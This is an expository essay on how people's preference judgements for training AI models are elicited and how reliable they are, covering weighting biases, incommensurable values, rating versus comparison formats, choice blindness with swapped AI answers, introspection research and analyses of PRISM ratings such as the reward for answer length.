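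Warning people about the bias doesn't always help. In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (2008), Hämäläinen and Alaja asked local residents and university students to weight objectives for regulating a lake and river system, and tried to prevent the bias through instruction and training. Most students avoided it, but for nearly all the residents, an objective's total weight still grew in proportion to its number of parts. Crowdworkers may well resemble the residents more than the students, especially if they get less training than either group.

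However, group averages can exaggerate the evidence. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) point out that averages over large groups tend towards equal weights. An objective listed as one of three entries will then average about a third of the weight, and the same objective split into two of four entries will average about half, which reveals little about how any individual responded. In a later experiment, reported in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen found that splitting an attribute could lower its weight as well as raise it, and could change its rank. They suggest that people's numbers mostly reflect how they rank the attributes and only partly how strongly they feel. If so, the gap between an 80 and a 60 on an importance scale is only a rough guide to how much more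 one attribute matters to someone than another.

Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose instead that people start by giving every entry the same weight and then don't adjust the weights enough. But Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, examined 61 environmental and energy decisions and found no general tendency towards equal weights. They did find that the structure of the list can substantially influence the weights, so the problem also occurs outside laboratories, whatever its cause.

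### When neither answer is better

A person might be unable to choose between two values even if a form defined its words, stated what was at stake and balanced its list. Suppose a novelist asks an AI model whether a draft is any good, and a crowdworker compares a frank answer with a kind one and thinks that neither is better. The two may still not be equally good in the crowdworker's view. If they were, any improvement to the frank answer, such as removing a small factual slip, should make it better than the kind one, and the crowdworker may not think that it does.

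Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, and credits Ruth Chang with the name. It runs as follows, where A+ is a slightly improved version of A:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
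3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good, because anything better than A would then also be better than B.

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang argues that two things can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equally good. Chang calls this fourth relation being "on a par". For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. To argue that they are still comparable, Chang imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the last. The series ends with a sculptor who is clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang thinks that a small difference in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

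The weak point is the assumption that a small difference can't make two things incomparable. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough of them does. Comparability could disappear gradually along the series of sculptors in the same way.

A common reply to the small-improvement argument similarly holds that "better than" may be vague, as "bald" is, so that for some pairs it is neither true nor false that one is better. The crowdworker's hesitation would then show only that the frank and kind answers are a borderline case. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument doesn't distinguish incomparability from this kind of vagueness. Other philosophers think that one option is always better or the two are equal, and people sometimes don't know which. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *The case for comparability*, go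 further and argue that comparability never fails, based on how comparative words work in ordinary language. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reject one set of their arguments, which relies on the principle that a good thing is always better than a thing that isn't good.

This dispute affects which remedies could work. If the crowdworker doesn't know enough, more time or information should help. If the trouble is vagueness, developers could adopt a more exact standard, although it would be partly arbitrary. If the answers are on a par, neither remedy would work, and the form would need an option other than "A is better", "B is better" and "they are equal". The Bradley–Terry model can't represent that option, because it gives each answer a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A crowdworker's hesitation looks much the same in all three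 cases, so preference data alone can't show which one applies.

The encyclopedia also describes the view that a comparison makes sense only in a particular respect. A legal career may be better than a musical one for financial security and neither better nor worse for a sense of purpose. The question "Does honesty matter more than kindness?" doesn't specify a respect. The crowdworker might be able to say which answer would help the novelist's next draft more, and which would help the novelist's mood more, without having a view on which matters more overall.

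### Comparisons people think are wrong to make

People sometimes refuse to compare two values because they find the comparison offensive. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-off" for an exchange between a sacred value, such as a child's life, and an ordinary one, such as money. In an experiment that Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on saving a sick boy or on the hospital's other needs. Participants condemned the administrator who chose the hospital's other needs. They also thought less of one who saved the boy after long deliberation than of one who did so at once. When the choice was between the lives of two children, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off, participants thought better of an administrator who deliberated for a long time.

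A crowdworker may react in the same way when a form asks how much extra usefulness would make up for a racist remark. Giving racism the worst possible score is quick and shows where the worker stands, but the worker may be refusing the trade rather than estimating how much usefulness it would take. An analyst who reads the score as an estimate will be surprised when the same worker accepts a mildly insensitive answer because it is much more useful than the alternative.

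Outrage at a comparison doesn't prove that the values are incomparable. The hospital's other needs presumably included other patients, and participants might have been more forgiving if the story had mentioned those patients. Marttunen and colleagues cite some evidence that people give environmental and social objectives more weight than economic ones, possibly because they seem morally more important or more socially acceptable. The evidence also suggests that this is most likely when the consequences are unclear, so describing what each side would gain or lose may make a trade-off less objectionable as well as better defined.

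### Ratings, rankings and forced choices

Even with the same words, stakes and options, people may answer differently when the form changes. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) argues that RLHF is partly a kind of survey research, because it elicits, filters and combines human judgements. It also argues that current practice falls well short of survey researchers' own standards, including construct validity, which means that a question measures what its designers think it does. The argument is based on a critical reading of OpenAI's public reports and product documents since 2017, so it may not hold for other companies or for OpenAI's unpublished practices.

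When a survey asks people to rate values, they can give every value top marks, but if it asks for a ranking they have to put one last. Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick compared the two methods in 1985, using qualities that American adults consider important in a child. Both methods produced much the same overall order of importance, but they differed in how the values seemed to relate to one another. This is partly because moving obedience up a ranking must push something else down, which can make two values look opposed even when people are glad to have both. Ratings have the opposite problem, because people can avoid choosing between values altogether.

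The preference reversals described earlier, in which gamblers chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, show that even the order of two options can depend on how people are asked. A price is an amount of money, so setting one probably draws attention to how much a bet could win, while choosing leaves more room to think about the odds. Similarly, in 2023 Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover found that ratings and side-by-side comparisons of the same AI answers implied different preferences about 60% of the time. Their annotators tended to reward dense answers when rating and accurate ones when comparing. The models were far weaker than today's, but better models wouldn't necessarily remove the inconsistency, because it was in the annotators' judgements.

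Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested the effect more directly by having the same people use both formats. They recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course and used 720 pairs of answers from a dataset published by Anthropic. Each annotator rated answers separately for quality from 1 to 5 and, at another time with the items reshuffled, compared them in pairs, choosing A, B or neither. Two people judged every pair. The researchers didn't define "quality", to leave room for personal interpretations.

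An annotator's ratings and comparisons implied the same preference 60% of the time. In about 12% of cases, one format favored answer A and the other favored answer B. In the remaining 28%, the annotator had a preference in only one of the two formats. Two different people using the same format agreed almost as often, 54% of the time with ratings and 59% with comparisons. These percentages somewhat understate how consistent annotators were with themselves relative to each other. On a measure that corrects for chance and penalizes opposite preferences more than smaller disagreements, they agreed with themselves more (0.50) than with each other (about 0.4).

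The pairs that caused serious disagreement were also mostly different in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that an item's difficulty depends more on the task's design than on the item. The experiment can't quite show this, because nobody did the same task twice. The kidney experiments showed that people sometimes change their answers when an identical question is repeated, so some of the 40% mismatch must come from that. With only two judges for each pair, chance also strongly affects which pairs look contentious. The results do undermine the common belief that comparisons are more reliable than ratings, since annotators agreed about as much with both.

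Annotators in this experiment had no preference in 20% of their comparisons. On a form without a "no preference" option, they would have had to choose A or B each time. If they chose at random, this would do little harm, because the choices would split evenly and a Bradley–Terry model would learn that the two answers were about equally good. If they leaned towards the longer answer, the model would learn a preference for length that they didn't have. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can shift the pattern of answers dramatically.

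Such options also make it easy for people to skip a question they could have answered with another minute's thought. "No preference" might mean that two answers are equally good, or that the person can't compare them, doesn't understand the subject or would rather not say. Developers need to respond differently to each of these, but they can't tell them apart if the form has only one box for all of them.

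### Same values, different question

In most experiments nobody knows what participants really value, so it's hard to tell whether a new format has changed their values or only how they report them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* by assigning the values. Participants learned a simple computer game in which a delivery vehicle gains 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, loses a small number for each move and can collect coins. They then watched pairs of short clips and said which clip in each pair they preferred.

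Even when people agree on how many points each outcome is worth, "prefer" can mean more than one thing. A vehicle that collects coins while driving away from its destination may earn more points during a clip than one that heads straight there, even though the second vehicle makes better decisions. The researchers call the points earned in the clip its partial return, and how far the moves fall short of the best possible ones its regret. An algorithm that learns from people's choices has to assume that they judge by one or the other.

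The researchers first displayed one of these two numbers beside each clip, without telling people to use it. Compared with a group who saw neither number, participants made choices more in line with the one they saw. This is only a proof of concept, because nobody could calculate such numbers for real users without already knowing their values.

Next, the researchers taught people to calculate either points earned or regret and to use that number when choosing. With 10 people in each group, both kinds of training clearly affected choices. In a different game afterwards, those trained on points earned kept the habit, but those trained on regret showed no significant change. The researchers suspect that calculating regret, which was harder, had worn them out. People also tended to judge by the quality of decisions without any training, which left less room for change.

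Finally, they changed only the question, giving each of three groups of nine people a different one: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift towards judging by points earned, while asking about decision-making had no significant effect.

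These groups are small, and the researchers excluded many people for poor understanding or inattention, including 33 of the 60 in the wording experiment. In the training experiment, they excluded nine of the 19 untrained people but only one of the 11 trained on regret, so the groups that remained may have differed in more than their training.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present training and question wording as ways to make people's choices fit an algorithm's assumptions without changing what people value. This description is reasonable for the game, where everyone has the same points table and the researchers can check choices against it. A value such as fairness has no such table. If a developer trains annotators to apply one definition of fairness, the training may help them express their own view more clearly or replace it with the developer's, and the data could look equally consistent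 either way.

More consistent choices didn't always help the algorithm either. In the original game, a reward function (a rule that scores moves) performed worse when learned from people trained to judge by points earned than when learned from untrained people, apparently because choices based on points fit too many possible rules. The effects of wording were also hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that lead to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it earned. Instead, people shifted significantly towards judging the quality of the decisions.

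## Can people tell what drives their own judgements?

When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reworded a question about the delivery game, some people's choices shifted, and they may not have known that the wording had affected them. Developers often ask people to explain their judgements anyway. NVIDIA's annotators had to justify each choice, and PRISM participants had to rate how much each quality had mattered. These explanations are only useful if people can tell what led them to a judgement, and psychologists have disagreed for almost fifty years about whether they can.

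### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) make the best-known case against self-knowledge in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because shoppers tend to put off choosing until they have looked at everything. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

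Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the mental process behind a judgement. When asked to explain the judgement, they name a cause that seems plausible, much as they would when explaining a stranger's behaviour. Their explanation is correct only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

A less famous experiment supports this more directly. Students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving a description of the baby's messy crib out of some copies made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same, so those who had were no better at judging its effect.

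In another experiment, closer to the rating of AI answers, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and acted either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and students said these had made them like him less. But all three were essentially the same in both versions, so their dislike of him must have come first. A crowdworker put off by an answer's tone could likewise mark it down for accuracy, then sincerely give inaccuracy as the reason for rejecting it.

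### When people do know

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses. They had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Position was also at most one influence among several, so a shopper who named a different one could have been right. Wilson later accepted that the 1977 claims were too strong.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might accurately report that she felt each pair of stockings in turn and thought the last was smoother, without knowing that its position made it seem smoother. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help developers much, because they want to know which features of an answer caused people to prefer it.

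*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argues that the reliability of people's reports on their own thinking depends on what they have to report. People who think aloud put into words whatever is in short-term memory at that moment, and such reports are generally sound. Reports become unreliable when people have to infer something they never paid attention to, as the shoppers probably did with position. On this account, a crowdworker who mutters "is that dose right?" while reading a medical answer is giving good evidence. If the same worker explains some minutes later why the answer seemed trustworthy, that explanation is weaker evidence. Explaining thoughts can also change them, but simply voicing them usually doesn't.

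People can report quite well how much each factor influenced their choices when they know what the factors were. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described in a table of nine attributes such as size or kitchen quality. They then reported how much each attribute had counted. The average correlation between these reports and weights estimated from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films, where 1 would be a perfect match. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. About half the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations fell only slightly without them.

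Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to an observer, who earned a bonus for working out the weights. The observers' correlations were lower, at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. Participants therefore seem to have known something they couldn't have got from general ideas about homes or from looking back at their own choices. However, they may have been relying on what they already knew about their tastes.

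These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the 1977 claim. But the conditions were favourable, because the table named every attribute and the researchers had told participants to notice how they were choosing. An AI answer comes with no such table, so readers, much like the shoppers, can respond to its length or confident tone without thinking of either as a consideration.

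### Defending a choice one didn't make

People sometimes give reasons for their choices that can't be true. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why. In three of the 15 rounds, they used sleight of hand to give participants the other photograph instead. Participants objected to only 13% of the swaps. In many of the other cases, they explained what they liked about a face they had just rejected. The researchers called this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

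Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, ran a similar experiment on moral opinions. People filled in a paper survey about general principles and current controversies. A concealed slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements but left people's marks in place. When participants discussed their answers, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked moments earlier.

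A person who can argue both sides may still have a view. If Zaller and Feldman are right that most people hold considerations for and against, a reversed survey answer may simply remind them of those on the other side. But a developer who read only the person's argument couldn't tell that it contradicted their first answer.

### Swapped AI answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the method on the task that produces preference data. Fifty crowdworkers on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After ten of the choices, Wu asked them on a new page to explain why the answer they had chosen was better. Six times, the page showed that answer. The other four times, it showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it.

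Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four. Their reasons after an undetected swap were about as long as their genuine ones and took about as long to write. One worker had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page replaced it with one that described Lucifer itself as a planet, and the worker praised the replacement's "specific and accurate information".

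Most of the reasons were less striking. Wu had AI raters sort them by which answer they referred to, and checked the results by hand.

| What the worker wrote about | Swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The answer originally chosen | 69 | Praise for details about Columbus that only the original contained |
| The answer swapped in | 42 | Praise for a list of steps that the original lacked |
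| Nothing specific to either | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

Workers clearly defended the rejected answer after about a fifth of the swaps, but more often their reasons fitted their original choice. Wu reads this as implicit memory, meaning that the choice left a trace even though the worker didn't notice the swap. These workers may also have remembered exactly why they chose an answer and typed the reason without rereading the page. In that case, they missed the swap through carelessness but reported their reasons accurately.

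The design also made swaps easy to miss. Workers could no longer see the original pair, and nothing on the page showed whether they had chosen A or B. The texts were short and unfamiliar, and some pairs may have been very similar, because the selection rule only required them to differ by a little over a tenth of their characters. Many preferences were probably weak to begin with, since workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and chance would give 50%. Wu reports that people in the moral survey caught between a third and a half of the changes at the time, which suggests that they kept better track of opinions they cared about.

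The definition of detection was also strict. Workers had to write explicitly that the answer on the page wasn't the one they had selected, and those who only called it a bad answer counted as missing the swap.

The swaps cast doubt on using written reasons to check whether a worker really preferred an answer, because these workers wrote fluent explanations for answers they had turned down. The 91% doesn't estimate how many preference labels are wrong, since workers made each choice before the swap and Wu didn't ask them to choose again. In separate experiments in the same paper, Wu trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels, but ordinary annotation software doesn't reverse anyone's choice.

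### Noticing and saying nothing

Some people notice a swap and keep quiet. In Wu's study, nine of the 39 workers who never objected described the manipulation in a final questionnaire. Earlier experiments found this to be more common. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 12 of 32 people in Singapore objected to at least one swapped face at the time, and another 12 mentioned the swaps when the researchers asked whether there had been any problems. Among the adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, detection rose from about 10% at the time to more than 50% afterwards.

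People might claim to have noticed a trick once someone hints that there was one, so *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could identify what had been changed. In two experiments, 64 participants chose between photographs or faces and were sometimes then shown the picture they hadn't chosen. Later, they had to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing every pair. They identified 135 of the 206 swaps they hadn't reported, or about 66%, and rarely picked pairs that hadn't been swapped. Their pupils also widened, a common sign of surprise, when the wrong picture appeared, even if they said nothing.

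Ten people in the photograph experiment never objected to the swaps. Nine of them said afterwards that they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up reasons for the picture in front of them. Several other participants had assumed they had pressed the wrong key.

The 66% figure doesn't carry over directly to crowdworkers. Participants identified 115 of the 138 unreported swaps with colour photographs but only 20 of 68 with black-and-white faces, which are harder to remember. Two short AI answers on a subject that doesn't interest the crowdworker may be similarly hard to remember. Participants could also have worked out some swaps afterwards, by recalling a picture and realising they would never have chosen it.

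Wu considers the distinction immaterial, because a worker who notices and says nothing leaves the same record as one who doesn't notice. But it does affect what developers should do. A worker who suspects a misclick needs a button for correcting it. One who has forgotten the choice needs to see both answers while explaining it, which Wu points out many professional platforms already allow. Neither will help a worker who never had a clear reason, though guided interviews may help some people recall how they decided.

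### Certain, but out of reasons

People sometimes hold a moral judgement firmly and can't defend it, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt called moral dumbfounding. In interviews that Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy described in 2000, students heard a story about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students condemned them. When a student mentioned the risk of pregnancy or emotional harm, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled that out. Many students ran out of reasons without changing their minds. Haidt took this as evidence that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons later.

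Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman challenged this in 2015. They found that many people didn't believe the affair would be harmless. A person with that doubt has a good reason to condemn it, even if the interviewer refuses to accept that reason. Others thought incest was wrong in itself, whatever its consequences. When the researchers set aside everyone who endorsed one of these reasons, hardly any dumbfounded people remained.

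In 2020, Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire doesn't show that the judgement rests on it. They excluded people from the dumbfounded group only if they had also given the reason in their own words and, in later experiments, applied it consistently to other cases. Dumbfounding reappeared under this standard. Some of the people they counted as dumbfounded may still have had a reason that they expressed badly or applied unevenly, as people often do with principles they sincerely hold. The size of the effect depends heavily on how much evidence researchers demand before crediting someone with a reason.

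A crowdworker who writes "this is just wrong" beside an AI answer may be stating a principle that seems to need no defence, or may doubt a fact in the conversation without saying so. Discarding the judgement because the worker gave little reason for it would lose information in either case.

### Reasons that change the preference

Asking people for reasons can also change what they prefer. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that expert tasters had ranked far apart. Ratings from students who simply tasted and rated the jams correlated fairly well with the experts' ranking (0.55), but ratings from students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam hardly correlated with it (0.11). Wilson and Schooler suggested that people wrote about whatever was easiest to describe, then adjusted their ratings to match what they had written.

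Agreement with experts is an odd test of taste, since people can reasonably like different jams from the ones experts recommend. Wilson and other colleagues used a better test in 1993, when they let students choose a poster to take home. Those who had analysed their reasons were less happy with their posters a few weeks later. In 2000, John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons also worsened people's judgements of advertisements, but improved their estimates of factual quantities.

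Maio and Olson's experiments on truisms suggest that values can shift in the same way when people don't have arguments ready. Wu's recommendation that workers set out explicit criteria before committing to a choice is therefore risky. The practice would probably help with checking facts or code. But if the question is whether a reply to a grieving user is kind, workers may settle on criteria that are easy to write down, such as whether it offers condolences, and then choose the reply that meets those criteria over the one that moved them.

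Collecting the reason after the choice avoids that problem, but workers may then give the kind of plausible story that Nisbett and Wilson described. Developers can still use such a story as a hypothesis. If a worker says an answer won because it was concise, developers can show the worker other pairs that differ mainly in length and see whether the worker keeps choosing the shorter answer.

### Watching people read

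Developers can also record what people do before they choose. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 crowdworkers compared pairs of AI answers on a page where all the text was blurred except a small area around the mouse pointer. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs, each read by three people, and shows which words each person uncovered, in what order and for how long.

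In 54% of trials, annotators went back to text they had already read, most often the answer they went on to choose. They tended to skip the ends of answers, especially those they rejected, which suggests that many decided partway through. Tracking what workers read can therefore expose a false explanation, such as when a worker says they rejected an answer for its closing advice but never uncovered the closing lines.

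Reading records are much worse at showing why an annotator chose an answer. One annotator lingered over an odd remark about mayonnaise being used as a weapon, then chose the answer that contained it. The annotator may have chosen that answer because the remark was amusing, or in spite of it. Of the annotators who reread anything, 74% finished on the answer they chose. The researchers suggest that these annotators were making a final check, but an annotator might also favour an answer because it was the last one they looked at, as the shoppers may have done with the stockings. Uncovering text with a mouse is also slower and less natural than ordinary reading, so people may read differently without the blur.

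de Langis and colleagues propose flagging annotators who repeatedly reread as possibly unsure. Their own results call for a narrower rule. Rereading in general was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, while going back and forth between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed. A simple count of rereadings would flag both groups.

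## Do the priorities people state match what they reward in AI answers?

Psychologists can estimate how much tone or accuracy counted in a worker's choices by working backwards from a large number of that worker's judgements. A record of what the worker read can't show this. Researchers can compare the estimate with what the worker claims to care about. Developers need to know how well the two match because they train reward models on ratings and personalise assistants according to what users say they want.

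### Working backwards from judgements

The method is called policy capturing. Researchers show one person many cases that differ in several known respects and record a judgement of each. They then use regression, a statistical technique, to find the weights that best reproduce those judgements. Suppose a crowdworker rates answers that vary in accuracy and warmth, each scored from 0 to 10. The fitted equation might be:

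rating = 20 + 6 × accuracy + 2 × warmth

A worker might give accuracy three times the weight of warmth when judging AI answers. If the same worker says the two matter equally, the stated weights don't match those inferred from the judgements. Inferring weights this way requires many more judgements than there are qualities, and the qualities have to vary separately.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) uses the same idea to study AI creative writing. The researchers trained a separate model on each reader's judgements to estimate how much each feature of a text mattered to that reader. They then sorted readers into two groups using only these estimates, without asking anyone to describe their own taste. General readers were mostly in one group, while a set of readers that included literature students was split between the two.

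Psychologists also use policy capturing to test self-insight, meaning how well people know their own weights. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the early research in *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment* (1971). They concluded that people's reports only partly matched the inferred weights. People tended to overestimate how much minor considerations counted and underestimate how far they relied on a few major ones.

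Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found more self-insight when they used an easier task. They showed people a set of inferred policies, and many could pick out their own. People may therefore know more about their judgements than they can express as numbers. However, failing a recognition task may not show poor self-insight. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors looked for their own prescribing policies among those of other doctors. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated themselves than the ones researchers had inferred from their decisions, so a doctor who fails to recognise an inferred policy may just find any list of weights hard to read.

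Chen and colleagues describe self-insight in this research as "real but partial", which fits the results of Morris and colleagues' experiments on homes and films. When someone's stated priorities poorly match the weights inferred from their judgments, they may lack insight. But they may also have judged inconsistently, which makes the inferred weights unreliable, or the researchers may have measured something other than what the person meant.

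### Consistent choosers who overstate what they considered

Keswani and colleagues compared stated and inferred weights in their study of kidney allocation. They questioned at most 132 participants, all of whom had completed all five sessions. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly each of the eight facts about a patient had influenced them for or against choosing that patient. They also ranked the facts by influence and could describe their strategy in words.

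The gap between scores and inferred weights was largest among the people who chose most consistently, who might be expected to know their own weights best. They had relied on only a few facts but still reported others as relevant, which is the error that Slovic and Lichtenstein described. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, and the groups did not differ significantly in how well their rankings or written strategies matched their choices.

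The scoring scale may have caused part of the gap. The researchers ignored whether a score was for or against, so each fact effectively had a strength from 0 to 3. Someone who gives the main fact a 3 and the other seven a 1 has given the main fact only 30% of the total. A person whose choices depended almost entirely on one fact could show this only by giving most of the others a zero, which would mean saying they had no influence at all. Ranking avoids the problem because people don't have to say how large each influence was.

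### Nearly everything is important

PRISM recorded both people's stated priorities and their ratings of AI answers. Kirk and colleagues found that the importance people gave a quality in the survey correlated only weakly with how much they later said it had mattered in choosing an answer, and with how well they thought the chosen answer had done on that quality. The two later ratings correlated strongly with each other, except for safety.

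Kirk and colleagues suggest several explanations. People may find it hard to state preferences without a situation in mind, or may say what they think researchers want to hear. Some may care about safety but find none of the answers safe, or never raise a subject where safety matters. Others may value safety in general but enjoy talking to a rude model for the length of a paid task. The correlations can't show which explanation is right. They also compare one set of self-reports with another, so they don't show whether people's priorities matched the ratings they gave.

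Chen and colleagues compared the priorities participants stated with what they rewarded, using their ratings of 29,347 answers to opening messages. The averages for the three sets of sliders, which all run up to 100, show one of the difficulties.

| Quality | Importance in general | Importance in choosing the answer | How well the chosen answer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 90 | 83 | 82 |
| Factual and informative | 89 | 79 | 79 |
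| Well written | 87 | 83 | 84 |
| Safe | 81 | 72 | 85 |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76 | 66 | 69 |
| Creative | 70 | 62 | 64 |
| Reflects the person's values | 54 | 67 | 74 |

The general ratings for the top three qualities bunch close to the maximum. A rating of 95 for helpfulness reveals little about someone who gave almost everything 95. Chen and colleagues therefore standardised the ratings within each person:

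relative priority = (rating − the person's average rating) / the standard deviation of the person's ratings

The standard deviation measures how widely a person's seven ratings are spread. Suppose two people both rate helpfulness 95. The first has an average rating of 90 and a standard deviation of 5, which gives helpfulness a relative priority of 1. The second has an average of 65 and a standard deviation of 20, which gives it a relative priority of 1.5. Helpfulness therefore stands out more among the second person's ratings.

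Standardising the ratings removes any information about whether someone cares about all seven qualities or hardly any of them. It also stretches small differences, so someone whose ratings run from 96 to 100 can end up with the same relative priorities as someone whose ratings run from 20 to 100. It can't be applied to people who gave all seven the same rating. The researchers repeated their main test with the unstandardised ratings and got a similar result.

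Reflecting the person's own values is the only quality that scored higher as a reason for a particular choice than as a general priority. People may have underestimated how much they would care about it. But they could mark a quality as not applicable, and they did so for values in 21% of the conversations where they could choose any topic. The average score of 67 therefore leaves out many of the conversations in which values seemed irrelevant.

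### Three ways to measure a quality

To test whether people reward what they say they prioritise, researchers have to measure how factual, safe or creative each answer is. Chen and colleagues did this in three ways. The table uses factuality as an example, and its last column gives the average result across all seven qualities.

| Measure | How it works for "factual and informative" | Link with stated priorities |
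|---|---|---|
| A text feature | Counts numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 |
| A combination of features | Adds up 12 text features, weighted by how well they predict that people will find an answer factual | 0.33 |
| Other people's perceptions | Averages how factual other participants found the chosen answers of the model that wrote this one | 0.85 |

The link is the number γ in this equation:

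a person's weight on a quality = the average weight + γ × the person's relative priority

If γ is zero, people's stated priorities don't predict what they reward. The estimate was almost exactly zero using text features but clearly positive using other people's perceptions. For example, people who gave safety a high priority tended to give relatively high ratings to models that other participants considered safe. The combination of features gave an estimate in between, which the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish from either of the other two.

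These comparisons are between answers to the same message, rated by the same person, so they aren't affected by some people rating more generously than others. The researchers built the second and third measures using data from half the participants and tested them on the other half.

The effect is still small. With γ at 0.85, an answer whose model does better on a quality by one standard deviation gains about 1.7 more points from a person whose relative priority for that quality is 1 than from a person whose relative priority is −1. By comparison, the typical gap between the best and worst answers in a conversation was 52 points.

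The link also varied widely between qualities. On the third measure, it was strongest for helpfulness (1.50) and good writing (1.43). For reflecting the person's own values it was 0.17, too small to distinguish from zero. But this measure is badly suited to values because it relies on other people's reports of whether a model's answers reflected their own values, which may be quite different from the rater's. If participants disagreed about what those values should be, the measure would miss even a perfect match between stated and rewarded values.

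### The length effect

The strongest predictor of ratings was answer length, which the survey didn't cover. Ratings rose 5.56 points for each standard deviation of length. They also rose 1.93 points per standard deviation for lists and headings, and fell 2.14 for language typical of refusals and disclaimers. Among the text features meant to match the survey's qualities, the strongest predictor was similarity in meaning between the answer and the user's message, at 3.69 points. Cautious phrases made almost no difference.

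Participants could have preferred longer answers for what the extra words contained rather than for length itself. They tended to see longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, two qualities many had called important. Most answers in PRISM were also short, with a median of 57 words, so a long answer often had only one more paragraph than a short one. Today's assistants often write several hundred words, and users may well react differently to an extra paragraph in an answer that already has ten.

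Some participants brought up length themselves in the comments they wrote after each conversation. Chen and colleagues found that 7% had asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones. People who tended to ask for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation in how often they asked. The link held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so participants weren't just describing ratings they had just given. Participants' relative priorities for the seven named qualities didn't predict how much they rewarded length.

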